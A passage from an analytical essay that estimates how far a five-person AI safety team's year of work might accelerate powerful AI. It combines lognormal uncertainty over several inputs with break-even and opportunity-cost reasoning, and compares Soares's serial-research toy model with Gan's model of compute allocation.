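| Share of effort (s) | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 47 seconds | 79 minutes |
| Relevance (q) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Persistence (f) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.2 minutes | 14 minutes |
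| Labour elasticity (e) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Software fraction (w) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 minutes | 11 minutes |

The team brings AI forward by about two seconds if the inputs are all at their low values and about 20 hours if they are all at their high values. The technique route has a similar spread, from two seconds to five hours, when the chance of adoption ranges from 2% to 30% and the chance that the method is still missing ranges from 0.25% to 37%.

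These extremes are very unlikely. If each input has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding its high value, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all five do so is about one in three million. A more realistic calculation treats each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the product of several independent lognormal inputs is also lognormal. The calculation has four steps:

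1. Divide each high value by its low value and take the natural logarithm. For s, this is ln 100, or 4.61.
2. Square the five results and add them. The squares are 21.2 for s, 4.8 for q, 2.3 for f, 1.9 for e and 0.7 for w, which makes 30.9.
3. Take the square root, 5.56. The high end of the combined 90% interval is exp(5.56), or about 260, times the low end.
4. Find the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of low × high. Multiply the five middles by 365 days to get the median.

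The median is about 6 minutes, a little below 8 because the midpoints for w and f are 0.46 and 0.42 on this scale. The 90% interval runs from 23 seconds to 99 minutes, and the mean is 26 minutes. The method is approximate because these distributions give q and f each a 3–4% chance of exceeding one, which is impossible.

Dividing each square by 30.9 gives the part of the variance in the logarithm that comes from each input: 69% from share of effort, 16% from relevance, 7% from persistence, 6% from elasticity and 2% from the software fraction. For a small team, knowing exactly how well researchers can make up for missing compute (the elasticity) would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from 25 seconds to 91 minutes. Agreeing on who counts as a frontier researcher would narrow it much more. If that put the field at between 5,000 and 20,000 people, the interval would run from 1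 to 34 minutes.

### When the ranking changes

Wider ranges can change which input matters most. If the estimator knew nothing about the team's subject, q might lie anywhere between 0.02 and 1, and would then account for 37% of the variance, compared with 51% for s. Persistence (f) can become the largest source of variance. For a milestone ten years away, with research input growing threefold a year, f could be as low as 0.004. If its range ran from 0.004 to 0.9, f would account for half of the variance and s for a little over a third.

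The inputs are also unlikely to be independent. An estimator who counts only the designers of frontier training methods as the field should judge the team's year of work by the same strict standard, so a high s tends to come with a low q. If their logarithms have a correlation of −0.7, the 90% interval narrows to between 47 seconds and 48 minutes, and the mean falls to 13 minutes. Relevance drops from second place to last among the inputs, because its variation now offsets part of the variation in s.

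Elasticity (e) and persistence (f) are also linked, through λ, the exponent that measures how much extra research effort helps. A higher λ means that the team's labour adds more today, but also that growth in everyone else's effort speeds up later progress more, which shrinks the team's head start. Suppose labour has half the weight in research input, and research input grows 4.5-fold before the milestone. Raising λ from 0.4 to 1 then raises e from 0.2 to 0.5 but lowers f from 0.55 to 0.22. Their product is 0.11 in both cases, so a large disagreement about λ hardly affects the answer.

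Lognormal ranges also can't represent a delay. In the earlier case where two of the five team members would otherwise have gone to frontier companies, the team's net relevance is −0.1, so the team delays AI by 2.6 minutes.

### Means and rare large effects

The mean is four times the median because the possible speed-ups extend much further above 6 minutes than below it. The true speed-up has only a one in five chance of exceeding the mean, and about half of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possibilities.

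The median is the better guide to what probably happened. But if every lost day does the same harm, the expected harm is the mean number of days lost multiplied by the harm per day. A small chance of a large speed-up can raise the mean well above the median, so reporting only the median leaves out most of the expected harm.

Funding many teams doesn't average out the uncertainty, because their estimates can share the same errors. Fifty similar teams would speed up timelines by an expected total of 21 hours, but if the field is ten times smaller than assumed, all fifty estimates are too low. In the extreme case where the estimates share every error, the median total is only five hours, with a small chance of several days.

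The mean also rises when the estimator is less certain. If the estimator widens the range for s to cover fields of 200 to 500,000 people, the median stays at 6 minutes but the mean rises to 2.7 hours, although nothing about the team has changed. Before relying on a mean, an estimator should check that the extreme values producing it could really occur.

A team's effect also depends on luck in research. Even if the inputs were known perfectly, 8 minutes would be an average over many such teams, most of which would have no effect on timelines. For example, a team with a one-in-180 chance of bringing AI forward by a full day would bring it forward by 8 minutes on average.

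Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that unconventional work rarely moves timelines, but can move them a lot when it does. He advises both unconventional and mainstream researchers to be careful about what they publish. Even an extra one-in-a-thousand chance that the team's approach causes a ten-day speed-up would add 14 minutes to the mean speed-up, more than the whole labour estimate.

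We can't be confident that such chances are zero. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) criticises the argument that safety researchers can discuss capabilities freely because capability researchers have already thought of everything they might say. Some questions have what the essay calls a high surface area, with many interlocking parts and many lines of thought that might help. Specialists can't have followed all of them, so an outsider's idea may be new. Cameron D. admits to not knowing what people should do about this. Even a new idea is unlikely to speed up frontier models, though, because laboratories already have more ideas than they have computing power to test, and an untested suggestion on a forum has to compete with all of them.

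The product of inputs also counts only the team's own labour, leaving out the money and attention that investors or competitors might add after seeing the results. In early 2023, Christiano estimated that $10 billion of extra investment sped up timelines by one to two weeks, which implies $0.5–1 million per minute. At that rate, a demonstration that drew an extra $4–8 million into AI would double the team's 8 minutes. The cost per minute is higher now because total investment is larger. Few reliability papers attract any investment, but a product or a popular benchmark might have most of its effect this way.

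Some critics apply this reasoning to the whole safety community. They count the founding of the leading AI companies as part of the community's capability work, which makes its share of acceleration over the past decade very large. Defenders answer that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the community's public warnings about AI. That rule is fair for judging a movement's history, but it is less relevant to a project planned for next year.

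### What speed-up would change the decision?

An estimate with a 260-fold interval can still settle a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. To check this, the estimator calculates the break-even speed-up, at which the harm from acceleration would equal the project's benefit, and considers whether the true speed-up could be that high.

Suppose that the harm of a lost day is one day less of safety research before powerful AI arrives, and that 1,000 people do such research (another illustrative number). Each lost day then removes 1,000 person-days of research. The team contributes 5 × 365, or 1,825, person-days in its year. If its work is as useful as everyone else's, it breaks even at a speed-up of 1.8 days, more than 300 times the middle estimate. Under the lognormal calculation, the chance of a speed-up that large is about 1 in 6,000. The far tail of an assumed distribution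 deserves little trust, but the team should still go ahead even if the chance were a hundred times greater.

The same reasoning supports an argument from opportunity cost. Defenders of the 2026 plan to make AI better at conceptual reasoning point out that most alignment work has some unwanted side effect if it succeeds. It is therefore not enough to reject a project because it might speed up AI, or because some other project wouldn't, since the alternative has its own difficulties and risks. The decision should depend on how large the side effect is compared with the good that people would give up by avoiding it.

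One participant in the earlier debate over RLHF estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The middle inputs give a similar answer: 10% × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.6%, or 2.2 days a year. With a persistence of one half, powerful AI arrives 1.1 days earlier for each year of such work. If avoiding all of this acceleration made safety research 10% less useful, the researchers would give up the equivalent of 36 days of their work each year to avoid bringing powerful AI 1.1 days closer. This would be worthwhile only if an extra day before powerful AI arrives were worth more than 33 days of today's safety research.

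A ratio of 33 is high but not absurd. The lost time comes just before powerful AI arrives, when many more people, and many AI systems, may be working on safety. Some defenders of RLHF research think that most current safety work is less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger. If a late day is worth 33 of today's, the five-person team's break-even falls from 1.8 days to 79 minutes. This is inside the 90% interval for the speed-up, and there is about a one in fifteen chance that the true speed-up is larger. The mean speed-up is 26 minutes, so the project still does more good than harm on average, but by a factor of three instead of about a hundred.

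Much depends on why late days are valuable. If they are valuable because researchers can study better AI systems and get help from them, then acceleration also has a benefit, which is more time with those systems. Suppose a contribution puts AI one day ahead and half of that head start is gone by the arrival date. Researchers lose a day with roughly today's AI but gain half a day with more advanced AI, since the later stages now take longer. The gain cancels the loss if time with advanced AI is worth twice as much, and exceeds it if that time is worth ten times as much. But if late days are valuable because governments will have passed laws and universities will have trained more researchers by then, there is no offsetting gain, and the contribution simply removes half a day at the most valuable time.

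A commenter on Soares's essay cares most about the period between people understanding the basic shape of powerful AI and AI reaching strong superintelligence, and guesses that each doubling of this period is worth 0.5–1% of the future's value. If the period would last three years, shortening it by a day would lose 7 to 13 millionths of that value, and shortening it by 8 minutes would lose less than a tenth of a millionth. The commenter also suggests that keeping the AI systems in use close to what is technically possible could help lengthen the period. A project that made existing models more reliable might bring the systems in use slightly closer to that limit.

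### If time can't be replaced

All these break-even figures are based on the assumption that more people can make up for less time. Soares rejects this. In his toy model, making powerful AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people are available. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the work that caused the speed-up also completed all 900 divisible person-years.

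In this model, losing time causes failure only if it leaves less time than is needed. If 26 years are available and 25 are needed, the world can lose one year and still succeed, but not two. Nobody knows how much time there is to spare, so suppose that any amount up to ten years is equally likely. Losing 8 minutes then has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of turning success into failure.

Whether the team should accept that chance depends on which part of the research it does. Soares puts work that needs new theoretical concepts at the serial end and work based on observing current models at the parallel end. The team's training method belongs near the parallel end. If other people would finish the parallel research in time anyway, the team's contribution adds nothing to safety in the toy model, so even a one-second speed-up is too much. Soares is more favourable to theoretical research that might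 also advance capabilities, partly because it addresses the bottleneck and partly because he expects its researchers to be more careful about publishing.

His evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks that fields are often built on slightly wrong concepts, and that a new generation has to learn them before somebody young enough finds better ones. He also thinks that general relativity needed years of one person's concentrated thought, and that a crowd could not have produced it in a month. The examples make it plausible that *some* safety research is like this. They don't show how much of the research is like this, or that the rest is useless without that part.

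*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result with an economic model. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But customers wait longer for better services, and the world is exposed for longer to the hazard at each level of capability. Neither the opportunity-cost argument nor Soares's toy model includes these two drawbacks of delay.

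In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point, even under the best such policy Gan tested. Most of the reduction therefore comes from extra safety research, and little from extra time. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing computing power to safety before it knows which safety technology will work, unless the safety work also advances capability.

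The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how safety knowledge grows. In Gan's model, it grows with computing power, while in Soares's, part of it also takes years that computing power can't shorten. Nobody has data that could decide between them. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, research that takes 25 years, as in Soares's numbers, would fail with or without the team's 8 minutes, so losing them would make no difference. A serial bottleneck makes small speed-ups dangerous only if the research has a real chance of finishing in time, either because it needs far less than 25 years or because AI systems can do the thinking much faster than people.
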